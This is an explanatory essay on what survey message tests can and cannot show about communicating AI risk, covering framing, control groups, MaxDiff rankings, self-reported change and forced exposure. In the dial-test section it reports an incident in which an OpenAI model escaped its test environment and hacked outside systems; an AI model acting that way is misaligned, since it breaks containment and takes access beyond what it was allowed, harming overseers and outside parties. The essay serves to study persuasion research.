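# What message tests can and cannot show about communicating AI risk

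## What is a message test, and what question does it answer?

A message test is a study that shows people one or more messages and records their reactions, so that someone can choose between the messages. Advertisers and election campaigns have run such tests for decades. Groups that worry about AI risk, meaning harm from artificial intelligence on any scale from lost jobs to human extinction, now run them too. They want to know whether to talk about people who might die, generations that might never be born, or work and children. Campaigners and their funders use the results to decide what to say and what work to pay for.

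Suppose a campaign wants a law requiring companies to test their AI systems for safety, and it has drafted two leaflets. Message A warns that an AI disaster could kill people alive today. Message B warns that it could prevent all future generations from being born. The campaign can afford to print only one, and it will judge them by how many readers say they support mandatory safety testing.

### Same facts, or different facts

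The two leaflets differ in their frame, the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes. Scholars have used the word loosely, so Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separated what a speaker emphasizes from what a listener considers relevant. A framing effect occurs when the speaker's emphasis shapes what the listener considers relevant, along with the listener's preferences. Druckman divided framing effects into two kinds, and the difference matters a good deal for interpreting tests of AI risk messages.

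An equivalency frame restates the same facts in different words. The standard example is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One group of participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. Support for the certain option was therefore 50 percentage points lower (22% against 72%), although the outcomes were identical. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* gives another numerical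 example, in which a politician can say how many families lose their homes each day or how many lose them each year. Either figure can be calculated from the other.

An emphasis frame stresses some considerations and leaves others out. One of Druckman's examples is government spending on the poor, which people tend to support when told that it helps poor people get ahead and oppose when told that it raises taxes. Both statements may be true, but they give different reasons, and someone who changes their mind between them has responded to that difference.

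Nearly all AI risk frames are of this sort. Message A makes a claim about what could happen within the reader's lifetime, and message B makes one about the very long run. A reader could believe one and doubt the other, or believe both and care about only one. In the disease experiment, the researchers could attribute the whole gap to wording because nothing else had changed. Messages A and B differ in content as well as presentation, so if A beats B, the campaign can't tell from the totals which of the two caused the difference.

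A test of two leaflets, one about "people alive today" and one about "future generations", compares those leaflets, not the two frames in general, because each frame can be worded in many ways, some of them bad. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote three messages for each of six AI risk themes, and a single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme.

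Few tests in this field change only the wording of a message. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came close in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited published articles about AI into two versions, one that described the systems in human terms and one that avoided such terms. For example, the first version said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the second referred to the mechanisms behind them. Arguably, "think" makes a claim that "mechanisms" does not, so even this edit changed more than wording. Readers of the two versions had much the same views afterward. This is some reason to expect content to usually matter more than phrasing in this area, though it is one study of one kind of phrasing.

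### Why the control group is there

If a campaign shows message A to a thousand people and 63% of them then support safety testing, it has learned almost nothing about the message's effect, because most of them may have supported testing already. To measure the effect, the campaign would need to know how the same people would have answered on the same day without seeing the message, which nobody can observe.

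A message test randomly assigns each participant to message A, message B or a control group, which sees no message or an unrelated one. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, prior views on AI, and traits that nobody thought to measure. If an alarming story about AI breaks on the morning of the survey, it reaches all the groups alike. Any difference between the groups' answers afterwards therefore comes from the messages or from chance.

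This works only if everything else, including the questionnaire, stays the same. Druckman recounts a classic survey that asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist newspaper reporters. The share saying yes was 36% when the question came by itself and 73% when it followed a question about whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. Few leaflets could change answers that much. If readers of message A answered a few warm-up questions about AI disasters and the control group did not, the difference between the groups would partly reflect those questions rather than the message.

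The comparison gives the average treatment effect, which is the mean outcome among those who saw a message minus the mean outcome in the control group. This is a net figure, so an effect of three percentage points could mean that the leaflet won over 30 people in every thousand and put off none, or that it won over 80 and put off 50.

### The leaflets in numbers

Say the campaign recruits 3,000 people and puts 1,000 in each group. Support for mandatory safety testing is 60% in the control group, 63% after message A and 62% after message B. The estimated effect is therefore 3 percentage points for message A and 2 for message B.

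A different sample of 3,000 people would have given slightly different percentages. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling chance. For a proportion *p* in a group of *n* people, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. In the control group that is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000), or about 1.55 points, and in the message A group it is about 1.53 points. The estimated effect of message A is the difference between two uncertain percentages, so it is less certain than either. Its standard error is √(1.55² + 1.53²), or about 2.2 points.

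Statisticians usually report a 95% interval, which runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate. If the campaign repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true effect. For message A the interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the results are consistent with a leaflet that wins over seven people in a hundred, one that does nothing, or even one that does slight harm.

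The gap between the leaflets is harder to detect. Message A leads by 1 point, and the standard error of that gap is again about 2.2 points, so the interval runs from about −3 to 5. The uncertainty is as large as before, but the gap is only a third of the size of the earlier difference. This is usual when comparing two competent messages on the same subject.

If the campaign had no view beforehand about which leaflet was better, the results make the odds roughly two to one that A is. Both cost the same to print, so the campaign may as well print A. But it shouldn't announce that people respond more to present lives than to future generations, and a funder shouldn't redirect a budget based on these results.

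### Three questions that sound alike

People who commission message tests tend to ask which message "works". That word covers at least three questions, and an answer to one can be useless for another.

The campaign compares the group that received message A with the control group to find out whether the message has any effect on people. In the example, it may have had one.

To find out whether a message moves people more than another message does, the campaign compares A with B and leaves out the control group. If support in the control group had been 66% instead of 60%, message A would still lead message B by a point, but both leaflets would have lowered support. The ranking can be the same whether all the messages help, none of them help or all of them backfire. Two leaflets might also each raise support by ten points and tie, in which case it hardly matters which one the campaign prints.

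The 3,000 answers cannot show whether using the message would change what happens in the world. For that, readers would have to come across the leaflet outside a survey and pay attention to it, probably while opponents of the law were making their own case. The change of view would have to last, some readers would have to act on it, and legislators would have to take notice. *How climate movements can use social media*, a London School of Economics research summary, describes a cautionary example from climate campaigning. People said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but when researchers tried messages on 350,000 people, the urgent and directive ones did better.

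A message test also depends on what counts as moving someone. Yanni, who asked on an online forum whether anyone was testing AI safety outreach, listed five things worth measuring: whether people remember a message and who it came from, whether it gets them to act, whether it improves their feelings about the topic, whether it catches their attention, and what it makes them think of. The same leaflet may not do best on all five. Yanni used "persuasion" to mean getting people to act, while many researchers would use it to mean a change in a survey answer, so two people who agree that one message is more persuasive may mean different things.

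### The main formats, and who uses them

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different messages and compare the groups' answers, as in the leaflet example. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran such an experiment in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults who read about different AI harms. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the message about human extinction ranked last on the experiment's index of willingness to act.

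In a before-and-after survey, the same people answer questions, take in a message and answer again, usually with no control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used this format with the audience of a talk at Harvard.

In maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, people repeatedly pick the best and the worst message from small sets, and the analyst turns their picks into a relative ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues used it to test 18 messages with 1,063 Americans.

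In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so that researchers can see which passages please or annoy them. The group then discusses the script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests in July and August 2026.

In a field experiment, researchers send people messages in everyday life, for instance as advertisements, and record what those people do. This format comes closer than the others to showing what effect messages have in the real world.

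Message tests can lead to large decisions. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that campaigns should talk about jobs and children, and that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants more public pressure for AI regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives similar advice based on the British trial. Engagious used its first round of dial tests to rewrite a script. Warnings from the heads of AI companies had not convinced conservatives, so the second version replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked outside systems. The firm now recommends making the argument in a fixed order: present problems, that incident, future catastrophe, and then regulation.

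Companies and advisers on the other side of the argument can also run message tests. *Persuasion with precision*, by the consultancy Teneo, tests arguments in favour of AI in the United Kingdom. Only one argument produced a measurable shift, raising support for AI from 45% to 56%. People who read message A in a campaign may have already heard that pro-AI argument, or may hear it the following week.

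## Do existing tests of AI risk messages measure persuasion?

A message persuades people if they think or act differently than they would have without it. Most of the AI risk tests that campaigners cite measure something related, such as which message people prefer or how much they think a message changed their views. These results can still be useful, but a campaign can't conclude from them alone that a message persuades people.

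### Picking the best and worst of four

The MaxDiff test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025 covered 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages drawn at random. Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last.

The simplest way to score such a test is to count:

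score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

A message scores 1 if people pick it as best every time they see it, −1 if they always pick it as worst, and 0 if they pick it as best and worst equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues interpret a zero the same way.

Every question produces exactly one best message and one worst. These cancel out, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must add up to zero. Unless all six themes tie, some theme must come last with a negative score, regardless of how the messages affect people's views.

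Suppose the campaign for mandatory safety testing tries out messages A and B alongside a leaflet about jobs and another about children. Suppose also that the jobs leaflet raises support for testing by 8 percentage points, the children leaflet by 7, message A by 6 and message B by 5. If people can sense which is strongest and which is weakest, which is a generous assumption, they will always pick the jobs leaflet as best and message B as worst. Message B will score −1, even though it raises support by 5 points. The scores could be the same if the true effects were 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

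Fitting a statistical model instead of counting, as many analysts do, doesn't remove the problem. In the usual model each message *i* has a strength *uᵢ*, and the chance that someone picks it as the best of a set is exp(*uᵢ*) divided by the sum of exp(*uⱼ*) over all the messages in the set. Adding the same amount to every strength multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by the same number, so the predicted choices don't change. Analysts can therefore use the model to estimate how far apart the messages are in strength, but no amount of this data can show which of them, if any, do better than saying nothing.

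This test had no control group to provide that reference point. Everyone saw a mixture of 60 messages, counting repeats, and the outcome measured was which messages they chose, not their views about AI. A theme's score also depends on the other themes tested. Existential risk was compared with themes such as jobs and children, and the same messages about it might have ranked first against messages about AI and copyright.

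A ranking also doesn't show why messages scored as they did. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. Any of these could produce a low score, but so could disbelief or a stronger interest in jobs. The first explanation fits poorly with another result in the same study, in which the children theme did well even though it reminded people in focus groups of two teenagers who had killed themselves. The researchers say their use of these psychological theories is inferential, and they call for controlled studies that show people different framings and then measure attitudes and behaviour.

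The paper also describes the task people were given in two ways. In one passage, the aim is to find the messages that would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In another, people choose the messages they find most and least compelling. Someone might find a warning about extinction the most compelling of four messages but be more willing to sign a petition about schools. The researchers' focus groups showed a similar gap. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This casts some doubt on the conclusion that jobs have the highest potential to mobilize people.

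MaxDiff still has advantages. When people rate messages one at a time, they tend to rate nearly everything highly, and some people give higher ratings than others. A forced choice avoids both problems and is easier than ranking 18 messages. It also collects many judgments from a small sample. Each message in this test appeared about 3,500 times. If the researchers had instead divided their 1,063 people among 18 messages and a control group, each group would have had about 56 people, and the standard error of each estimated effect on an outcome such as support for safety testing would have been about 9 percentage points. That experiment would have measured persuasion, but too imprecisely for the researchers to learn almost anything from it.

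### Can people tell which message persuades?

People in the MaxDiff test were judging messages, whether they were thinking about action or about how compelling the messages were. Researchers call the result perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing people say a message is, as opposed to how much it changes their views. The test is useful for choosing a message only to the extent that perceived persuasiveness predicts how much the message changes people's views.

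In a 2018 review, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe looked at 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual persuasiveness. The message that people judged more persuasive did persuade more in 58% of the pairs, which was not statistically significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' rankings on the two measures was −0.05, effectively zero.

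People who defend these judgements often cite *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007), which combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and measures of its actual effect. Dillard and colleagues concluded that such judgements are valuable when developing a campaign and when nobody can measure the actual effect, though they also raised the possibility of bias.

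Both figures can be right, because the 0.41 compares people and O'Keefe's figure compares messages. Suppose readers rate message A 6 out of 10 for convincingness and message B 7, but A raises support for safety testing by 3 points and B by only 2. Readers of either message who already worried about AI will probably rate it highly and support safety testing, while those who think the subject is silly will do neither. Ratings and support would therefore correlate across people even if the message changed nobody's mind. A campaign that went by average ratings would still choose B, although A raises support more.

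O'Keefe's review is older than the tests of AI risk messages, and people may be better at judging these messages than the ones in the review. Forced choices may also predict persuasion better than ratings do. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that MaxDiff resembles real decisions, in which people have to prioritize among competing options. That seems true of someone deciding which of several petitions to sign, but less true of someone who reads a single leaflet on the way to work. Until somebody checks MaxDiff rankings of AI messages against the messages' measured effects, a campaign could reasonably use a ranking to drop a few clumsy drafts from a long list, but the ranking would be a weak basis for abandoning a whole subject.

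### Three wordings for a theme

The therapist line that pulled down the mental health theme was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two mental health messages averaged zero, so if a theme's score is the average of its three messages, this line must have scored three times as far below zero as the theme did. It seems that one line failed and the other two were middling, but someone who saw only the theme averages would conclude that mental health is a poor subject for a campaign.

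The same doubt applies to every theme, even those with less obvious outliers. Let σ be the typical spread in scores across all possible wordings of a theme, and let *k* be the number of wordings in the test. The choice of wordings contributes a standard error of σ/√*k* to the theme's average, on top of the uncertainty from sampling people. If σ were 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1, three wordings would give a standard error of about 0.12. Surveying ten times as many people would not reduce this error, because they would read the same three wordings. The campaign with leaflets A and B has only one wording for each frame, so it can't even estimate σ.

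Trippenbach and colleagues also sorted their messages by tactic, such as warning of a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story, as the therapist line did. Each theme had only three messages, which left little room to try any tactic twice on the same subject. A bad result for a story about mental health might therefore reflect the subject, the storytelling or that particular sentence. The researchers conclude that theme matters more than tactic. The consistent scores of their three messages about children fit that conclusion, but the scores of the mental health messages don't.

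Researchers can match messages on some features. Trippenbach and colleagues kept theirs as similar in length as they could. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes another test, in which researchers generated stories with ChatGPT and then edited them to control their length and tone. Matching messages in these ways rules out that one did better because it was longer or angrier. It doesn't make any of the stories typical of its kind, and only writing more of them would help with that.

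The MaxDiff result is therefore decent evidence that Americans in October 2025 preferred these messages about jobs and children to these messages about existential risk. It is weaker evidence about the themes in general, and it does not show whether any of the 18 messages would have changed someone's mind.

### Headlines compared with no headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, made the comparison the MaxDiff test lacked. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all three.

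The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Participants in three of the groups each read five news headlines with the opening lines of the articles. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's covered harms that AI already causes, and the third's covered AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not be confused with differences in content.

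Afterwards, participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that this question combined how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in the second experiment they asked about likelihood and impact separately. In the third, they used all three measures.

Compared with the control group, people who saw the existential headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and 0.25 points higher in the third. On a scale from 1 to 10, the estimated rise in the third experiment was 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses. If all 69 effects were zero, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would still produce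 three or four false positives on average.

This is persuasion in the sense that survey answers changed, and the headlines that changed them were about the theme that came last in the MaxDiff test. The two results are compatible because people can find a message less compelling than one about their children and still believe it more than they did before.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test a criticism of existential risk campaigns, not to find the best message. Critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10, which narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third, the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points. The *p*-value for that estimate implies a 95% interval from roughly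 −0.2 to 0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely. The effects on the perceived likelihood of immediate harms were positive in both experiments but not significant after correction. These results are fairly good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make individuals care much less about present harms.

The experiments provide less evidence about public debate as a whole. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats them as evidence against the idea that existential risk narratives simply distract individuals, but leaves open how those narratives affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A minister with time for one AI bill may have to choose between risks in a way that someone filling in a survey does not.

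A campaign could also misread the finding that participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. That finding describes people's current opinions, but a message test is meant to measure what changes them. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly treat existing concern as a reason to campaign on jobs and relationships, citing polling in five countries in which 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Existing concern may well make people readier to act, but it may also mean that a leaflet about jobs repeats what they already think, while one about extinction could change their views more.

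The experiments have other limits for the campaign choosing between messages A and B. Each group read five headlines together, so nobody can tell which headlines caused the effect. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect might come from reading about AI at all. A participant's judgement about what AI could do also doesn't show whether they would support a law. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about a petition for responsible AI development and about AI policies, but the results in their article concern judgements of risk.

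### The same people, before and after

Kestin and Soares ran their before-and-after survey in March 2026, at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes, both raising counterarguments and prompting him to explain his case. The audience asked questions at the end.

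About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

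Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for this shift. The ratio compares two hypotheses about the 35 people whose answers changed. Under the first, each person was equally likely to go up or down. Under the second, each had a 29 in 35 chance of going up, which is the share the researchers observed. The observed pattern is 3,734 times as probable under the second hypothesis. This is strong evidence that answers tended to rise, but it doesn't show why they rose.

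The event most likely caused the shift, since little else could have affected the whole audience within an hour, but the arguments may not have been the only reason. People had just heard a speaker argue that AI is dangerous, in a room full of others who had chosen to come, and then answered the same question again. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, which is called a demand effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure and note that anonymous polling only partly relieves it. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the measured average shift overstates the real one.

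Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. However, the researchers asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and someone surprised by an hour of argument might decide in hindsight that they had known very little. That alone could produce some of the difference between the two groups.

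Comparing people with themselves has the advantage of removing the large differences between people, so 89 people can reveal a shift that two separate groups of that size might miss. The survey shows that the audience gave higher estimates afterward. A control group, such as people from the same mailing list who attended a talk on something else, would have helped show how much of the rise came from answering twice or from attending a talk at all.

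An earlier study used the same format on a larger scale. In early 2023, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. According to the group's *Paper Summary*, participants answered questions, read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI, and answered again. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

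Georgiadis also asked people to list events that might cause human extinction, and counted the item as effective for anyone who ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. By this measure, awareness increased in 40% of people on average, and in between 26% and 64% depending on the item. People who ranked AI lower did not count against the total, so the measure would still have shown an effect if answers had varied at random, with equal numbers going up and down. Few people could have gone down, because more than 90% had not mentioned AI at first, as Existential Risk Observatory reported in the discussion below the summary. But that also makes the rise less impressive, because someone who has just watched a CNN clip of Stephen Hawking warning about AI will naturally think of AI when asked a minute later what might end humanity.

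Videos raised the estimated probability of extinction by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. The videos featured Hawking and Elon Musk, while the articles came from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The difference could reflect the medium, the fame of the speakers or what they said. The study was an early sign that people would revise their answers at all, but it could not show whether they had changed their beliefs or were just remembering what they had recently watched or read.

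### Asking people whether they have changed

An even quicker method is to show people a message and ask how it affected them. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about AI risk, then asked whether it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks. The texts covered experts' warnings, the tendency of AI systems to interpret goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about gradually losing control. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 2% said less. Wilson concluded that short explanations can definitely influence people's views.

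The answer options favoured that result, because people could say that they were slightly, moderately or much more concerned but had only one option for being less concerned. The friends and family may also have wanted to be encouraging. A more basic problem is that people are bad at reporting how their own views have changed.

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, show that such questions can badly mislead researchers about whose views a message changes. They told Americans about Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When they asked whether the accusation made people more or less likely to support Cornish, 87% of Democrats said less likely, while most Republicans said it made no difference. They also ran an experiment in which some people read a profile that included the accusation and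 others read the same profile without it. Everyone then rated their support for Cornish on a seven-point scale. The accusation lowered Republicans' support by about 2 points and had almost no effect on Democrats' support (0.02 points).

The Democrats were never going to vote for Cornish, so they had no support to withdraw. Graham and Coppock argue that people in this position answer a question about change by giving their existing view, which the researchers call response substitution. When Graham and Coppock let people state their level of support first, the share reporting any change fell by 10 percentage points. Similarly, someone who has long wanted AI regulation may tell Wilson that the text made them "much more supportive" when they mean only that they strongly favour it.

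Graham and Coppock recommend asking for two levels instead. Wilson could have asked how concerned people were about catastrophic risks, and then how they would have answered if they had not read the text. People still misjudge how they would have answered, but by less. In the Cornish case, this method gave a drop of about half a point for Democrats and one point for Republicans, so it at least correctly showed which party had the larger drop. *How to ask about attitude change*, by the survey company SurveyMonkey, reports a comparison of the two formats on a new COVID variant. When asked directly, 39% of people said that the variant had made them more concerned, compared with 17% under the alternative. *Counterfactual format*, Coppock's guide to the method, advises pollsters to abandon direct questions about change immediately. A later correction to the original paper, *Errata on Graham and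 Coppock (2021)*, fixes four small errors and does not change its conclusion.

Wilson did randomize the texts, so the comparison between them is sounder than the headline figure, because any general urge to please or to express support for regulation should affect all four groups about equally. The average score for increased concern, on a scale from −1 to 3, was highest for the story about gradually losing control (1.88) and lowest for the text about literal goals (1.24). With about 25 people per text, Wilson found no statistically significant difference among the four. The study was adequate as a low-cost pilot for checking the materials and suggesting a text to try on more people.

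### Two rounds of dial tests

Engagious ran its dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women. The firm says the story of the escaped OpenAI model made catastrophic risks plausible in the second round and had a sizable persuasive effect.

That may well be right, but the firm changed several things at once. It added the escape, dropped the warnings from company heads, admitted in the script that AI risk can sound like science fiction, and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. The full extent of the incident was also coming out in the news at the time. Engagious notes that most participants had not heard of it before their session, which makes the news a less likely explanation, though participants might have picked up a general unease about AI without knowing the details. To isolate the escape story's effect, the firm would have had to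 give some groups in the same week an otherwise identical script without it.

Engagious recommends presenting the argument in a fixed order, and this advice has the same weakness. The firm reports that this order worked but gives no results for any other. It also tested a script in favour of rapid AI progress. Participants disbelieved the script's promises about health, food and the economy, and they didn't accept AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious concluded that the arguments were weak, but a company with money at stake might write a better script.

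In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems for risks, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This complicates the firm's emphasis on catastrophe. If the result holds more widely, a campaign that measured only belief in the risk could count a message as a success even though it added little to support for mandatory safety testing, because people already supported it.

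Focus groups are better than percentages at showing how people reason. The argument that AI makes people dumber was poorly received because AI users didn't think this was happening to them, although they worried about children. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals feared that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. These comments suggest what the campaign should address in the next draft of the leaflet, but they don't show how many voters share these doubts or whether answering them would change a vote.

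## What does a single exposure in a survey leave out?

A campaign could avoid most of these problems by running a proper experiment with a control group and asking about support for mandatory safety testing. The experiment would measure the effect of a single leaflet on people who are paid to read it, see no reply to it, and are asked for their views a minute later. Outside the survey, most people who get the leaflet will throw it away. Those who read it may already know the argument, hear the opposite one that evening, or see the same leaflet five more times before a vote.

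Some of these differences make the survey estimate too high and others make it too low, so the campaign can't correct the estimate by subtracting a fixed percentage.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

In a 1992 book, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. People first receive a message (they come across it and take it in), and then they accept or reject it. A survey experiment almost guarantees the first step, which is why researchers call the design forced exposure. It therefore mostly measures whether people accept a message once they have received it.

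If a leaflet changes nobody who doesn't read it, its effect on everyone who gets a copy is:

effect on all recipients = share who read it × effect among those who read it

Suppose message A raises support for safety testing by 4 percentage points among people who read it, but only 5% of recipients read it. Support among all recipients then rises by 0.05 × 4, or 0.2 points. A campaign that sends the message to 100,000 people would gain about 200 supporters. Applying the survey result to every recipient would predict 4,000.

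The share of recipients who read on can also change which leaflet is better. If message B raises support by only 3 points among its readers, but its front page gets 10% of recipients to read on, it raises support by 0.3 points across all recipients, more than A does. A would have scored higher in a forced-exposure test, because every participant had to read the assigned message.

A survey's average effect may overstate how much a leaflet about AI disasters persuades the people who choose to read it. These readers probably worry about AI more than their neighbours do, and many of them will already support safety testing, so the leaflet can't win them over. The survey average also includes people who would never have picked it up, and some of those might have been the easiest to persuade.

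### The price of being heard

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots*, combined both steps in one calculation to find out whether a political campaign could persuade voters more cheaply with AI chatbots than with ordinary advertising.

They began with two forced-exposure experiments. In the first, 5,198 people watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, or discussed the same proposal with a chatbot. The video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, an effect that had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later. The second experiment, with 5,267 people, covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and replaced the three-minute video with real campaign adverts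 of 30 to 60 seconds. Again the chatbot did no better than the adverts, which did slightly better on a five-point scale.

A message test would end there, with the messages tied. Chen and colleagues also asked what it would cost to show people each message.

They bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If each conversation has the 5-point effect from the experiment, it takes 20 conversations to gain one supporter, at a cost of about $74. Offering people $1 to take part brought this down to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a paid-survey website, brought it to $48.

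For the video, Chen and colleagues assumed that the campaign would pay $50 to show it 1,000 times as a YouTube advert that viewers can't skip. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain in that setting. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts overestimate persuasion. This reduces the 5-point effect to 0.05 points, which at 5 cents a view works out to $100 per supporter gained.

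The chatbot therefore looks cheaper, but that result depends almost entirely on the choice of 1%. With the median expert's 14%, the video's effect would be 0.7 points and each supporter would cost about $7. The video would be cheaper per supporter than even the cheapest chatbot option if it kept a little over 2% of its survey effect. Chen and colleagues did not reduce the chatbot's survey effect at all. They had some reason to treat the two differently, since a person typing replies to a chatbot must be giving it some attention. But they also noticed from the transcripts that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came through Meta, so their estimate of the chatbot's effect is probably too high. They acknowledge both assumptions. The chatbots ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may persuade better.

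The recruitment figures are more reliable than the dollar comparison. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) had a conversation in which they wrote at least two statements. A 5-point effect on those 73 people averages to about 0.04 points across everyone who saw the advert. Even a very persuasive chatbot, film or essay about AI risk would have a small average effect if so few people engaged with it.

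### When the message has already done its work

If participants have already met the argument in a survey message, perhaps in the news, the experiment measures what one more exposure adds. Even the control group may have seen the argument many times outside the survey. Political scientists call this earlier exposure pretreatment. Brian Gaines, James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk drew attention to the problem in a 2007 article on the logic of survey experiments.

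Suppose that support for safety testing would be 50% if nobody had heard message A's argument, and that hearing it for the first time raises support by 10 points. Suppose also that this effect lasts and that hearing the argument again adds nothing. If 80% of people have already heard it when the campaign runs its test, support in the control group will be 58%, because 80% of the 10-point gain has already happened. Support among those who read the leaflet will be 60%. The campaign will measure an effect of 2 points and may conclude that the argument is weak, although it accounts for 8 points of the control group's support. If everyone had already heard the argument, both groups would be at 60% and the measured effect would be zero.

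A null result could therefore mean that the argument persuades nobody, or that it had already persuaded nearly everyone it could before the test.

Druckman and Thomas Leeper took this further in 2012 with two studies. In one they controlled what participants saw before the main experiment, and in the other the earlier exposure had happened naturally. They found that earlier messages can change an experiment's results, but only if people have seen a similar message and its effect has lasted until the experiment. If people have forgotten an argument they heard, researchers can still persuade them with it again.

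This makes AI risk tests from different years hard to compare. When Georgiadis ran her surveys in early 2023, few participants had thought of AI as a possible cause of human extinction. By the time Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments a year later, newspapers had widely reported a statement in which AI researchers and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi's control group had already lived through a year of such headlines, so the rise they measured is the effect of reading five more. The effect of the whole subject entering the news could be much larger.

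Pretreatment can also distort a comparison between messages, because people have heard some arguments more than others. A newer message could show a larger effect in the test even if an older one had changed more minds overall.

The small measured effect of a familiar argument is the right number for a campaign choosing what to print next week, since next week's readers will have heard the argument too. But it could badly mislead a campaign deciding whether to abandon the argument altogether, since people may hold their present views partly because somebody keeps making the case.

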